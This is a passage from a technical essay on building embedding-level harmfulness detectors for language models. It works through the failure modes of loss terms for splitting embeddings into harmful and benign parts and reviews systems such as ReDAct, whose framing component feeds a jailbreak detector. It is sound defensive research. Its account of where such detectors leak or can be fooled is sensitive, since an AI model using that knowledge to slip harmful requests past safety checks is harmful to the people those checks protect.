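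### Reconstruction

A map can be invariant because it has thrown everything away, so something has to reward keeping information. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, draws the distinction this way: learning invariant features and separating factors are different goals, and the central difference is whether information survives. The reconstruction loss rewards its survival. In its simplest form the two components must add up to the original,

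$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i + b_i - e_i\rVert^2,$$

and in a more flexible form a trained decoder $D$ takes both components and returns an estimate of $e$, so that the loss is $\lVert D(h_i, b_i) - e_i\rVert^2$. DREAM uses the sum, while ReDAct, the system of Farzam and colleagues, uses a decoder.

Copying $e$ into one component and leaving the other at zero satisfies both forms. The sum has many more perfect solutions, since any $W_h$ at all will do if $W_b = I - W_h$, where $I$ is the map that leaves every vector unchanged. Some of these solutions look quite reasonable. Take a prompt with two units of harm and one of topic:

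$$e = 2u + v = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

Projecting $e$ at right angles onto $u$, the obvious way to measure harm, counts part of the topic as harm because $v$ points partly along $u$. The projection gives $h = (2.6, 0)$ and $b = (0, 0.8)$, so the harm score is 2.6, although the prompt contains only 2 units of harm. The other 0.6 comes from the topic, and this error grows without limit as the amount of topic increases. A harmless prompt with four units of topic, at $4v = (2.4, 3.2)$, gets a harm score of 2.4, which is higher than the spyware question's 1.6.

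Oblique projections, which need not delete at right angles, avoid the error:

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_b = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

They split $e$ into $h = (2.6 - 0.6,\ 0) = 2u$ and $b = (0.6,\ 0.8) = v$. The harm score subtracts 0.75 times the second number of $e$ from the first, which removes exactly the topic's contribution of 0.6.

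If $u$ and $v$ are known, a short calculation gives the same amounts. The inner products of $e$ with $u$ and $v$ are 2.6 and 2.2, and both are too large because each direction also picks up part of the other. The table of inner products between the directions, called the Gram matrix, records that overlap, and multiplying by its inverse removes it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2.6\\ 2.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

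*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) makes the same correction when projecting CLIP's image embeddings onto the span of several overlapping attribute directions.

Both splits rebuild $e$ exactly, since $(2.6, 0) + (0, 0.8)$ and $(2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8)$ are the same vector. They belong to one family,

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -a\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_b = \begin{pmatrix}0 & a\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

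in which $a = 0$ is the orthogonal projection and $a = 0.75$ the correct split. The reconstruction loss is zero for every $a$, so it gives no reason to prefer one value. For a prompt $su + tv$, the harm score is $s + (0.6 - 0.8a)t$. The invariance loss on equal-harm pairs, which differ only in $t$, is smallest when the bracket is zero, and that happens only at $a = 0.75$.

A variant called cross-reconstruction rebuilds $e_i$ from $h_i$ and the $b_j$ of another example on the same topic. *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* describes its use in MEAT, a successor to DREAM that separates meaning from language. For maps that already satisfy $h_i + b_i = e_i$, the error $h_i + b_j - e_i$ equals $b_j - b_i$, so this loss is the same as the invariance loss on $b$. With a trained decoder, the two losses differ because the decoder can learn to ignore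 one of its inputs.

### Similarity preservation

Reconstruction keeps information somewhere in the two components, but it does not make $b$ easy to use. Somebody who wants to search or cluster prompts by topic needs prompts on related topics to lie close together in $b$. A similarity-preservation loss takes a set $Q$ of pairs and compares the similarities in $b$ with reference values, most simply the cosines between the original embeddings:

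$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in Q}\bigl(\cos(b_i, b_j) - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)^2.$$

This loss has a useless solution, $b = e$, which preserves every similarity and removes nothing. The loss can also penalise the correct $b$. The Python question $v$ and the spyware question $u + v$ have the same topic, so the correct $b$ is $v$ for both, which gives a cosine of 1. Their original cosine is $1.6/\sqrt{3.2} \approx 0.894$ because they differ in harmfulness, and the loss penalises $b$ for not reproducing that difference.

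Restricting $Q$ to pairs with equal harm labels works well for distances but not for cosines. If harmfulness adds the same vector $u$ to both embeddings, subtracting one from the other cancels it, so a correct $b$ leaves the distance between them unchanged. It can still change their cosine. The spyware question $u + v$ and the poisoning question $u - v$ are both harmful, and their embeddings $(1.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.4, -0.8)$ have a cosine of 0. A correct $b$ turns them into $v$ and $-v$, with a cosine of $-1$. The shared $u$ makes the originals more similar than their topics are, and the penalty on the correct split is 1 for this pair, compared with 0.011 for the Python and spyware questions. Restricting $Q$ to the two equal-label pairs raises the average penalty to 0.5, from 0.27 over all six pairs of the four prompts.

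Squared differences between distances are therefore safer for equal-label pairs. Cosines are safe between harmless prompts, which contain no harm vector in this model. They are also safe between harmful prompts after subtracting the average harmful embedding from each one, provided that the harmful and harmless sets have the same mix of topics. Even the distance version assumes that equal labels mean equal amounts of harm. For example, the prompts $u + v$ and $2u + v$ are both labelled harmful and the distance between them is 1, but a correct $b$ gives a distance of 0.

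Restricting the pairs also removes any penalty on $b = e$. If $Q$ contains only harmless prompts, it doesn't constrain what $W_b$ does to $u$, so the invariance loss has to. Invariance requires $W_b u = 0$, and distance preservation requires $W_b v$ to have the same length as $v$. Together they determine $b$ up to a rotation or reflection.

### Orthogonality

An orthogonality penalty is meant to stop the two components from holding the same information. Farzam and colleagues penalise the squared inner product between them,

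$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle h_i, b_i\rangle^2.$$

The orthogonality loss penalizes the inner product of the harmful component $h$ and the benign component $b$. It is zero whenever either component is zero, which is a useless solution. A more serious problem is that orthogonal vectors can contain identical information. If $h = (x, y)$ and $b = (-y, x)$, the inner product is $-xy + xy = 0$ for every input, but $b$ is $h$ rotated by 90 degrees, so $h$ can be recovered exactly from $b$.

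Adding the reconstruction loss does not guarantee that the harmful and benign information is separated. Let $J$ be the quarter turn, and let $h = \tfrac12(e + Je)$ and $b = \tfrac12(e - Je)$. For $e = (2.6, 0.8)$, these are $(0.9, 1.7)$ and $(1.7, -0.9)$. They add up to $e$ and their inner product is zero, so the reconstruction and orthogonality losses are both at their minimum. But nothing has been separated, because each component is enough to rebuild the whole embedding.

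Meanwhile the correct split pays a penalty, because $2u$ and $v$ have an inner product of 1.2. The averages over the four prompts show how the terms interact:

| Split | Invariance | Reconstruction (sum) | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps zero | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $h = 0$, $b = e$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, a quarter turn apart | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonal projection | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct oblique split | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

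The orthogonality term penalises only the correct split, which is also the only split where the invariance and reconstruction losses are both zero. With the other weights at 1, raising $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$ above about 5.6 gives the correct split a higher total loss than copying $e$ into $b$. Even at $\lambda_{\text{orth}} = 1$, the term moves the best value of $a$ in the family above from 0.75 to about 0.67, so the harm score rises by 0.06 for each unit of topic.

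This conflict arises because the sum form places both components in the same space as $e$. A trained decoder removes the conflict. $W_b$ can map the topic to a coordinate that $h$ never uses, as $(0, t)$ instead of $tv$, and the decoder can undo the change. The inner product is then zero without hurting reconstruction. But this is very little evidence that the components hold different information, because the benign component could also hold a full copy of $h$ in those unused coordinates.

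Farzam and colleagues prove that the average squared inner product is at most the total loss divided by $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$. The bound is correct, but the quarter-turn example shows that this average can be zero even when leakage is complete. They also argue that the average is always above zero because goals and framings depend on each other, but statistical dependence does not imply a non-zero inner product. If the goal component used only the first half of the coordinates and the framing component only the second, their inner product would be zero for every prompt, however closely goals and framings were related.

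Other versions of the penalty also have gaps. *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* proposes ORACLE, which penalises the cosine between the components but counts negative cosines as zero. If sum reconstruction were the only other loss, $h = 2e$ and $b = -e$ would have zero loss, although they are two full copies that point in opposite directions. ORACLE's further losses penalise this solution heavily. Another version penalises inner products between the rows of $W_h$ and the rows of $W_b$. This penalises the quarter-turn copies, but also the correct split, whose rows are not at right angles either.

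A covariance penalty is closer to the purpose. It penalises any number in $h$ and any number in $b$ that rise and fall together across prompts. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier work that used such a penalty to separate an image's class from everything else. The penalty detects the quarter turn, because the second number in $b$ is then the first number in $h$. However, it detects only linear relations. It also penalises the correct components if they are correlated, as they are when harmful prompts in the training set are more often about security than about cooking.

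### Classifier terms

A classifier can supply direct supervision. Let $y$ be the harm label and $\text{CE}$ the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier that outputs probabilities. One classifier $c$ tries to predict harm from $h$, and another, $c'$, tries to predict it from $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \text{CE}(c(h), y) - \text{CE}(c'(b), y).$$

The maps and $c$ are trained to lower this total, so $W_h$ learns to make classification easier for $c$, and $W_b$ learns to make it harder for $c'$. At the same time, $c'$ is trained to lower its own cross-entropy, which makes it an adversary of $W_b$. Gradient reversal is a convenient way to train $c'$ and $W_b$ together. The classifier $c'$ receives ordinary updates, while a layer between $b$ and $c'$ flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches $W_b$. Farzam and colleagues experimented with adding this to their other losses.

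The term on $h$ and the adversarial term both have useless solutions that are easy to find. Setting $h = e$ satisfies the first, since $e$ predicts harm if anything does, and setting $b = 0$ satisfies the second. *LCIP* (2026), a method for rebuilding high-dimensional images from two-dimensional maps of them, pairs an adversary with reconstruction for this reason. The map's coordinates are one component, and an encoder produces a code for whatever the map has lost. The encoder and a decoder are trained together to rebuild the image, and the encoder is also trained to stop a third network, the adversary, from predicting the coordinates from the code. An empty code would defeat the adversary but ruin the reconstruction.

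Another weakness of adversarial training is that $W_b$ learns to defeat only the current classifier. Suppose the classifier $c'$ labels a prompt harmful when the first number in $b$ is positive. Reversing that number's sign makes the classifier wrong every time and its loss very high, but $b$ still contains all the harm information. The classifier will learn the new sign, $W_b$ may reverse it again, and training can cycle. A high adversarial loss at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that $b$ is clean, and the only way to check is to retrain a probe on $b$.

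### Limits on rank

A component cannot become a copy of $e$ if it is too small to hold one. Szabó and colleagues tested size limits as a remedy for this copying, which they call the shortcut problem. They rendered about 3,000 car models from 24 viewpoints and trained an encoder to return a viewpoint component and a car-type component for each image. Their cross-reconstruction loss required a decoder to rebuild each image from its own viewpoint component and the car-type component of another image of the same car. This loss allows the encoder to put the complete image into the viewpoint component and the decoder to ignore the car-type component.

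Szabó and colleagues gave the viewpoint component 2, 16 or 128 numbers and kept the car-type component at 1,024. With 2 numbers, the viewpoints separated well. Larger sizes made it harder to combine the viewpoint of one image with the car of another, and at 128 the model relied on the shortcut. They then added an adversary that compared genuine pairs of pictures of the same car with pairs in which the decoder had produced one picture from mixed components. With the adversary, the results no longer depended on size. They prefer the adversary because finding the right size by trial and error takes time.

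For linear maps, the limit can be exact. The rank of a map is the dimension of the subspace its outputs fill. If $h + b = e$ for every $e$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, the ranks of $W_h$ and $W_b$ must add up to at least $d$. If they add up to exactly $d$, the two output subspaces share only the origin, and every vector is a unique sum of one vector from each. A vector $x$ in the output subspace of $W_h$ equals both $x + 0$ and $W_h x + W_b x$, so $W_h x = x$ and $W_b x = 0$. The same argument applies to $W_b$, so each map leaves vectors in its own output subspace unchanged and sends vectors in the other's to zero. This rules out half-sized copies and quarter turns, because each map in those solutions has full rank and the ranks add up to $2d$.

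A one-dimensional harmful component can be written as $W_h = r\,p^\top$ with $p^\top r = 1$, where $h$ lies along $r$ and $p$ is the direction used to measure it. The benign map is then $W_b = I - r\,p^\top$. In the example, $r = u = (1, 0)$ and $p = (1, -0.75)$. The measuring direction $p$ is at right angles to the topic direction $v$ rather than parallel to $u$, so it gives zero for the topic. PISCO finds a measuring direction for each style by regressing a style label on the embedding. If its linear model holds, this direction likewise converges to one that gives zero for every content factor and every other style.

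If the rank is set correctly, invariance and sum reconstruction are sufficient in this linear model, and the orthogonality term can only make the split worse. For real embeddings, the correct rank isn't known in advance. If harmfulness needs three dimensions and $W_h$ has one, the other two must either stay in $b$, which raises the invariance loss, or be dropped, which raises the reconstruction loss. When both losses stall well above zero, the rank may be wrong, which is worth checking before adding more terms.

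### What pairs can and cannot identify

Same-topic pairs alone do not determine the harmful component. They require only that $W_b u = 0$, which holds for every member of the family with the free number $a$, including the orthogonal projection that misclassifies topic as harm. Adding equal-harm pairs fixes $a$ at 0.75. But equal-harm pairs do not constrain $b$, so without same-topic pairs (or a limit on rank) $b$ could remain a copy of $e$.

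In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divide a successful separation into two conditions, consistency and restrictiveness. For the harmful component, consistency means that $h$ stays the same when harmfulness is fixed and everything else varies. Restrictiveness means that changing harmfulness alone leaves the other component, $b$, unchanged. They prove that neither condition implies the other, and that consistency of one part is equivalent to restrictiveness of the remainder. With two factors, equal-harm pairs therefore test the consistency of $h$, same-topic pairs test the consistency of $b$, and consistency of both amounts to a full separation. Their definitions don't require the factors to be independent, so harm and topic may be correlated in the data, as they are in real prompts.

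In nonlinear models, training on pairs that share one property can leave the encoding of another property ambiguous. Szabó and colleagues consider an encoder trained on pairs of images known to show the same car, with no labels for the viewpoint. It could record the angle correctly for one type of car and as a mirror image for another. A decoder that also receives the car type can undo the reversal, so reconstruction is perfect, the rebuilt pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, and more pairs of this kind would not reveal the error. They call this the reference ambiguity, because each car ends up with its own frame of reference. It did not appear when they rendered the cars on a white background, but some viewpoints transferred incorrectly when they used photographs as backgrounds. In the harmfulness case, a nonlinear $h$ could use positive numbers for harmful security questions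 and negative numbers for harmful cooking questions. If the properties combine additively, a linear $h$ cannot reverse its sign by topic, but it can shift its zero point by topic, as the orthogonal projection does.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an encoder can recover the content that paired inputs share. They assume that a smooth, invertible process generates each input from a content block and a style block. Paired inputs have identical content but may differ in style, and style may depend on content. Under further conditions on how the style varies, an encoder that makes paired inputs agree and otherwise spreads its outputs as widely as possible recovers the content block up to an invertible map. The result supports InfoNCE, because comparing each input with many non-matching inputs approximates this spreading. It does not transfer directly to harmfulness,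 because the proof is for continuous factors and a harm label has two values.

"Up to an invertible map" means the component contains the right information, but in unknown coordinates. A one-dimensional linear $h$ could have either sign and any scale, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine which end means harmful. Content means whatever never varies within a pair. If both prompts in every equal-harm pair are in English and about the same length, language and length are part of the shared block, and the theorem does not rule out $h$ encoding them.

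### A synthetic test of invariance with reconstruction

In most experiments nobody knows the true components, but Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, constructed data for which they are known. They drew 5,000 vectors of six independent random numbers and multiplied each by a random matrix to give a vector of twelve. These twelve-number vectors serve as the embeddings and fill only a six-dimensional subspace. They then built transformations that each left some of the six hidden numbers unchanged and mixed the rest through a random block, with different blocks for different transformations. The encoder received only pairs of vectors from before and after a transformation, without the hidden numbers or any indication of which had changed.

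Their loss combined invariance with reconstruction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert f(T(x)) - f(x)\rVert_1}{\tau}\right] + 0.05\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x)) - x\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $T$ a transformation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. Without the second term, an encoder that outputs zero for every input would have a perfect score. Even with a weight of only 0.05, reconstruction was enough to prevent that. In the coordinates that the encoder learned, every transformation left alone exactly the numbers it should have, once the coordinates were put in the right order. The entries that should have been 1, for coordinates that a transformation leaves unchanged, averaged 0.946 with a spread of 0.042.

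The encoder could learn how many numbers each block should contain, which the loss did not specify, because the distance is the sum of absolute differences (written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$) instead of the squared distance. A change of $(1, 0)$ and the same change after an eighth of a turn, $(0.71, 0.71)$, have equal squared length, so a squared loss is the same for both. Their absolute sums are 1 and 1.41. Minimising the absolute sum therefore concentrates each change in as few coordinates as possible. Koyama and colleagues prove a related result for linear transformations, using a loss that counts the coordinates that change, and leave the nonlinear case open. The absolute sum is a trainable approximation to the number of changed coordinates.

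They also trained a nonlinear encoder on images of handwritten digits in random colours and orientations, using a version of the loss that groups coordinates. Rotating a digit and recolouring it changed separate sets of coordinates, and a third set stayed fixed under both. The overlap between the rotation and colour coordinates, where zero means none, was 0.00012, compared with 0.0016 for SimCLR, which uses a standard contrastive loss. A linear classifier identified the digit 58.4% of the time from the new encoder's output and 60.9% of the time from SimCLR's.

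For a harmfulness split, same-topic and equal-harm pairs could replace the transformations. The number of coordinates that change within same-topic pairs would then estimate how many dimensions $h$ needs, which would reduce the trial and error in choosing its rank. Language-model embeddings are harder than the original setting, where the hidden numbers were independent, the transformations were exactly linear and there was no noise.

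## Trained splits in print and the design choices they made

Literature searches have found no paper that trains linear harmful and benign maps on a frozen model with exactly the losses described above, though one may exist. The closest published systems differ in what they separate, what kind of map they use, or how they fit it.

ReDAct (Farzam and colleagues) has the closest set of losses and works on frozen language models, but it separates a prompt's goal from its framing, not harmful content from benign, and its maps are small nonlinear networks. *Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Zero-Shot Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains two linear maps that separate a sentence's meaning from its language, so that a search engine can match queries with documents in other languages. Its loss has no reconstruction term, and it almost certainly trains the encoder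 (the network that produces the embedding) as well. PISCO applies linear maps to a frozen model, but it separates an image's style from its content. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from malicious and benign inputs, but it computes a safety subspace from the two sets of activations by eigen-decomposition instead of training maps.

DREAM (2021), the oldest system in this group, uses two networks to divide a sentence embedding into meaning and language components. MEAT (2022) changed DREAM's losses, and ORACLE (2024) is a pair of extra losses for use with either.

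| System | Maps | Encoder | What rebuilds $e$ | Supervision | What keeps the parts separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | Two networks | Frozen | Sum of the parts | Translations, language labels | No dedicated term |
| MEAT | Two networks | Frozen | Sum, also with swapped parts | Translations, language labels | Adversary on the meaning part |
| DREAM or MEAT with ORACLE | Two networks | Frozen | As above | As above | Cosine penalty, clustering by language |
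| PISCO | Linear | Frozen | Content part alone | Restyled copies of images, style labels | Penalty on differences within pairs |
| Huang and colleagues | Linear | Trained, by implication | Nothing | Translations, language labels, English search data | Penalty on cross-products |
| ReDAct | Two-layer networks | Frozen | Decoder | Prompts that share a goal or a framing | Inner-product penalty, gradient reversal |

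### Linear or nonlinear maps

PISCO makes the strongest linear assumption of the group. It treats an embedding as $e = Az$, where $z$ lists the true style and content factors and $A$ is a fixed matrix that mixes them without losing any. The task is to find a matrix $P$ that undoes the mixing, so that $PA$ has a zero wherever a style output would respond to content or a content output to style. In the two-dimensional example, the columns of $A$ are the harm direction $u = (1, 0)$ and the topic direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A suitable $P$ gives

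$$PA = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of $P$ measures harm and ignores topic, and the bottom row does the reverse. A regression on harm labels would supply the top row. For the content rows, PISCO takes the top $k$ eigenvectors of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} (e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top,$$

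where the first sum runs over all $N$ embeddings and the second over the $n$ pairs made of an image and a restyled copy. With $\lambda = 0$ this is principal component analysis without centring, which keeps the directions that account for the most squared length. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the rank of directions in which paired inputs differ.

In the example with four prompts (Python, spyware, pasta and poisoning), that correction has to be strong to remove harm from the content output. At $\lambda = 0$, one unit of harm changes the content output by 0.78, nearly as much as the 0.97 for one unit of topic. At $\lambda = 1$ the two figures are 0.43 and 0.98, and at $\lambda = 10$ they are 0.05 and 0.83. The effect of harm reaches zero only in the limit $\lambda \to \infty$.

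A very large $\lambda$ is safer for images than for text. Software can change only an image's colours, so paired images differ only in style. The Python and spyware questions also differ in length and vocabulary. If such incidental differences cover most of the embedding space across thousands of pairs, a content map that has to remove them all keeps almost nothing.

*Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* proves that PISCO recovers the factors with high probability when $\lambda$ is large. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each label be a linear function of its factor plus noise uncorrelated with all the factors. A yes-or-no harm label may not meet this condition if harm comes in degrees. The paper motivates the linear model with a proof by Zimmermann and colleagues that image networks trained with InfoNCE can recover the true factors up to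 a rotation. That proof does not directly apply to language models, which learn by predicting the next token. In tests on three image datasets, discarding the style outputs made classifiers more accurate on images whose style had changed, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

Giving a map more freedom can make its outputs harder to interpret. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) presents GRACE, which rebuilds an image embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings for named concepts. GRACE first passes the concept embeddings through a map, and the paper compares four kinds. Weights agreed best with human judgements of similarity when the map left the concept embeddings unchanged. An unrestricted linear map or a small nonlinear network rebuilt the image embeddings more faithfully, but the weights agreed less with human judgements.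 GRACE uses an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the concept embeddings but can't stretch them. It was almost as faithful as those two maps and kept more of the agreement. Since the unrestricted linear map also lost agreement, making a map linear isn't enough to guarantee that a component means what its label suggests.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) trains a linear map on top of a frozen image encoder, starting from the identity to keep the output close to the original embedding $e$. The map is a square matrix $W$ with about 590,000 weights, compared with about 300 million in the encoder. The training loss depends only on cosines between transformed embeddings. The paper then fits a linear classifier to $We$ and an identical one to $e$, so any difference in performance must come from $W$.

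This comparison is clean, but it doesn't measure removal. A linear classifier with weights $w$ on $We$ computes $w^\top W e$, so it is also a linear classifier on $e$, with weights $W^\top w$. If $W$ is invertible, every classifier available after the map was available before it, and the map can only make a better one easier to find. A linear map removes a direction only if it sends that direction exactly to zero, so a square, invertible $W_b$ in a harmfulness split removes nothing. It could bring the Python and spyware questions so close together that $b$ appears free of harm information in a plot, while a retrained probe still detects harm from it perfectly.

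ReDAct's networks are nonlinear, so they can respond to combinations of features that a linear map can't isolate. For example, a request to kill a process may be innocent, and so may a mention of a flatmate's laptop, but the two together suggest harm. If the frozen model represents both facts but not their combination, a nonlinear head can compute the combination, so its output is weaker evidence of what the model itself represents. Nonlinearity also means that subtracting one prompt's output from another's no longer cancels what their embeddings have in common.

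### Putting the parts back together

In DREAM, the two networks each output a vector the same size as $e$, and the two vectors add up to $e$. Either one can therefore replace $e$ as the input to a later step. ReDAct's components are shorter and use their own coordinates. To pass on a prompt without its framing, one would have to choose a neutral framing vector, combine it with the prompt's goal vector and run the decoder. That combination may never have appeared in the decoder's training, and the result isn't guaranteed to be sensible.

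PISCO has a reconstruction term in another form. If the rows of $Q$ are its content map, the principal-component part of its objective equals the average of $\lVert e - Q^\top Q e\rVert^2$, the error when the embedding is rebuilt from the content part alone. This term rewards keeping everything, including style, in the content part, and only the penalty on paired differences opposes it. Huang and colleagues have no such term because their search engine compares only the meaning parts of queries and documents. If both maps discard some information, their objective penalizes this only when it affects the ranking. Their design would suit a harm detector, which needs only $h$, better than a system that has to pass on $b$.

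To reconstruct $e$, the decoder also needs information that is neither goal nor framing, such as the prompt's language and length, so the heads must encode it somewhere. Farzam and colleagues assume for simplicity that goal and framing account for everything in a prompt. In a harmfulness split, language and length belong in $b$, so two parts are enough.

A three-part linear split, for example into harmfulness, refusal and everything else, makes sense when a known confounder would otherwise end up in $h$. PISCO can already produce this, since it fits one row for each labelled style and a content map whose output must not change with any of them. It would need pairs in which refusal changes and harmfulness doesn't, such as a harmful request with and without a working jailbreak. PISCO's guarantee also implies that the style outputs keep the correlations of the true styles. This is useful here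 because models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so a method that forced the two outputs to be uncorrelated would have to distort at least one of them.

### Where the supervision comes from

The systems that separate language from meaning have the easiest supervision. A sentence and its translation share a meaning but differ in language, large collections of translations already exist, and nobody disputes which language a sentence is in. The ORACLE experiments used six million sentence pairs, half a million for each of 12 languages paired with English. Neither ReDAct nor a harmfulness split has a comparable supply of existing pairs.

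To use sentences that have no translation, Huang and colleagues require the meaning part of an unpaired sentence $k$ to be equally similar to those of a translated pair $i$ and $j$. If $\rho$ is the share of the total similarity that goes to $i$, the loss is $-\log\rho - \log(1-\rho)$, which is lowest at $\rho = \tfrac12$. Unpaired prompts could train $W_b$ in the same way. For example, the benign component of a question about poisons should be no closer to the spyware question's than to the Python question's.

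For linear maps on a frozen model, with inner products as the similarity, the requirement is $\langle W_b e_k,\ W_b(e_i - e_j)\rangle = 0$. If the benign components of the unpaired prompts span the whole output of $W_b$, the only solution is $W_b(e_i - e_j) = 0$. The invariance loss on the pair already enforces this, so the unpaired prompts add no further constraint. If harm moves the embedding in a different direction for poisons than for spyware, the unpaired poison question gives no information about that direction, and someone still has to write harmful and harmless versions of questions about poisons.

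### Terms that keep the parts apart

DREAM's losses reward a good meaning part and a good language part, but no term penalizes overlap between them. *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* found that the language part alone was enough to match sentences with their translations quite well. The language part must therefore contain some meaning, since a part that recorded only the language would be the same for every French sentence. The paper's remedy, ORACLE, combines its cosine penalty with a clustering loss that pulls the language parts of sentences in the same language towards a single direction.

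The tests used both DREAM and MEAT on three frozen encoders (LASER, InfoXLM and LaBSE). On held-out sentences, adding ORACLE raised matching accuracy for the meaning part and lowered it for the language part with every encoder. On Tatoeba, a standard collection of translated sentences, the results followed the same pattern except for DREAM on LaBSE, which lost 0.06 points.

The fall in accuracy for the language part is good evidence that less meaning leaks into it, but orthogonality may contribute little to that fall. If the clustering loss were zero, the language parts of all French embeddings would point in the same direction, and matching them by cosine would be no better than guessing, even without an orthogonality penalty between the parts.

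The evidence is weaker on leakage in the other direction, from language into the meaning part, which the paper calls semantic leakage. Suppose every French meaning part contained the same extra vector, at right angles to all the meanings. A probe could then identify French without error. But if the meaning vectors had equal lengths, the extra vector would not change which French sentence best matched an English one, so matching accuracy would not reveal the leakage. One result suggests that some language information remained. With InfoXLM, the average gap in accuracy between matching from English and matching into English was 15.6 points before ORACLE and 15.78 after. The paper attributes such gaps to training data that resembled matching from English. If the meaning part were free of language information, accuracy should depend much less on direction.

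Huang and colleagues use a better separation term. They multiply every number in one component by every number in the other, average each product over a batch, and penalise the sum of the squared averages. For $h$ and $b$ this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i b_i^\top \Bigr\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. ReDAct squares the inner product for each prompt before averaging. On the four example prompts, the two penalties rank the candidate splits in opposite order:

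| Split | ReDAct's penalty | Cross-product penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two full copies, a quarter turn apart | 0 | 0.40 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0 | 0.23 |
| Correct oblique split | 0.18 | 0 |

The correct split has no cross-product penalty because each topic appears equally often among the harmful prompts, so positive and negative products cancel. This requires a balanced batch. If three quarters of both the harmful and the benign prompts were about security, the penalty on the correct split would be 0.06. Subtracting each component's average before multiplying brings the penalty back to zero and turns the term into a covariance penalty. In the earlier set of 200 prompts, topic and harm are correlated, so this centring does not help and the correct split still has a penalty of 0.16.

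### How ReDAct works

ReDAct attaches to one layer of a frozen language model and splits each token's vector. A goal head and a framing head each map that vector to a shorter one. Each head is a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and an ELU activation. On Llama-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, each head's first layer has about 2.1 million weights. A decoder of the same design, but with 1,024 hidden units, concatenates the two shorter vectors and estimates the original from them.

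With $v_g$ for the goal component and $v_f$ for the framing component, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{g}_{\text{NCE}} + \mathcal{L}^{f}_{\text{NCE}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The InfoNCE terms have a temperature of 0.1, and the last term is an adversarial classifier with gradient reversal. Farzam and colleagues present the classifier as part of training in the main text but say in the appendix that they experimented with it, so it isn't clear that every reported result depends on it. The loss has no similarity-preservation term.

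They trained a separate module for each layer, for three epochs on the GoalFrameBench pairs. Training took about four hours for one layer of Llama-3-8B on a single H100 GPU, and about 128 hours for all 32 layers. The number of dimensions in $v_g$ and $v_f$ made little difference to how well the two separated, but it affected jailbreak detection, which is harder with many dimensions.

Training converged quickly on layers near the output and slowly on layers near the input. Farzam and colleagues speculate that goal and framing become easier to separate with depth. Vector length is another possible cause. In models of this type, vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, and squared reconstruction error grows with the square of their length. Without rescaling, a reconstruction weight of 1 therefore strikes a different balance at each layer. On some layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B,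 training had trouble converging.

Neither of ReDAct's components would serve as $h$ or $b$. The Python and spyware questions are both plain requests with no story around them, so their framing components should match. The goal component then holds their common topic and everything that distinguishes them, including harmfulness. InfoNCE treats any two different goals as a non-match, so training pushes the spyware question away from a question about poisoning a dog just as it does from the Python question. No loss term pulls harmful goals together. The harm labels serve to balance the training set and later to calibrate FrameShield, a jailbreak detector that uses only the framing component.

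### What the sufficiency proposition allows

The guarantee by Farzam and colleagues that each component determines its own factor takes the form

$$I(G; v_g) = H(G), \qquad I(F; v_f) = H(F),$$

where $G$ is the goal, $F$ the framing and $H$ the entropy, or total uncertainty, of each. It covers any solution that minimises the loss without the adversarial term, in the limit of unlimited data and a temperature approaching zero.

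The proof starts from the InfoNCE loss for a single prompt,

$$\ell_\tau = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j}\exp\bigl((\langle v, v_j^-\rangle - \langle v, v^+\rangle)/\tau\bigr)\Bigr),$$

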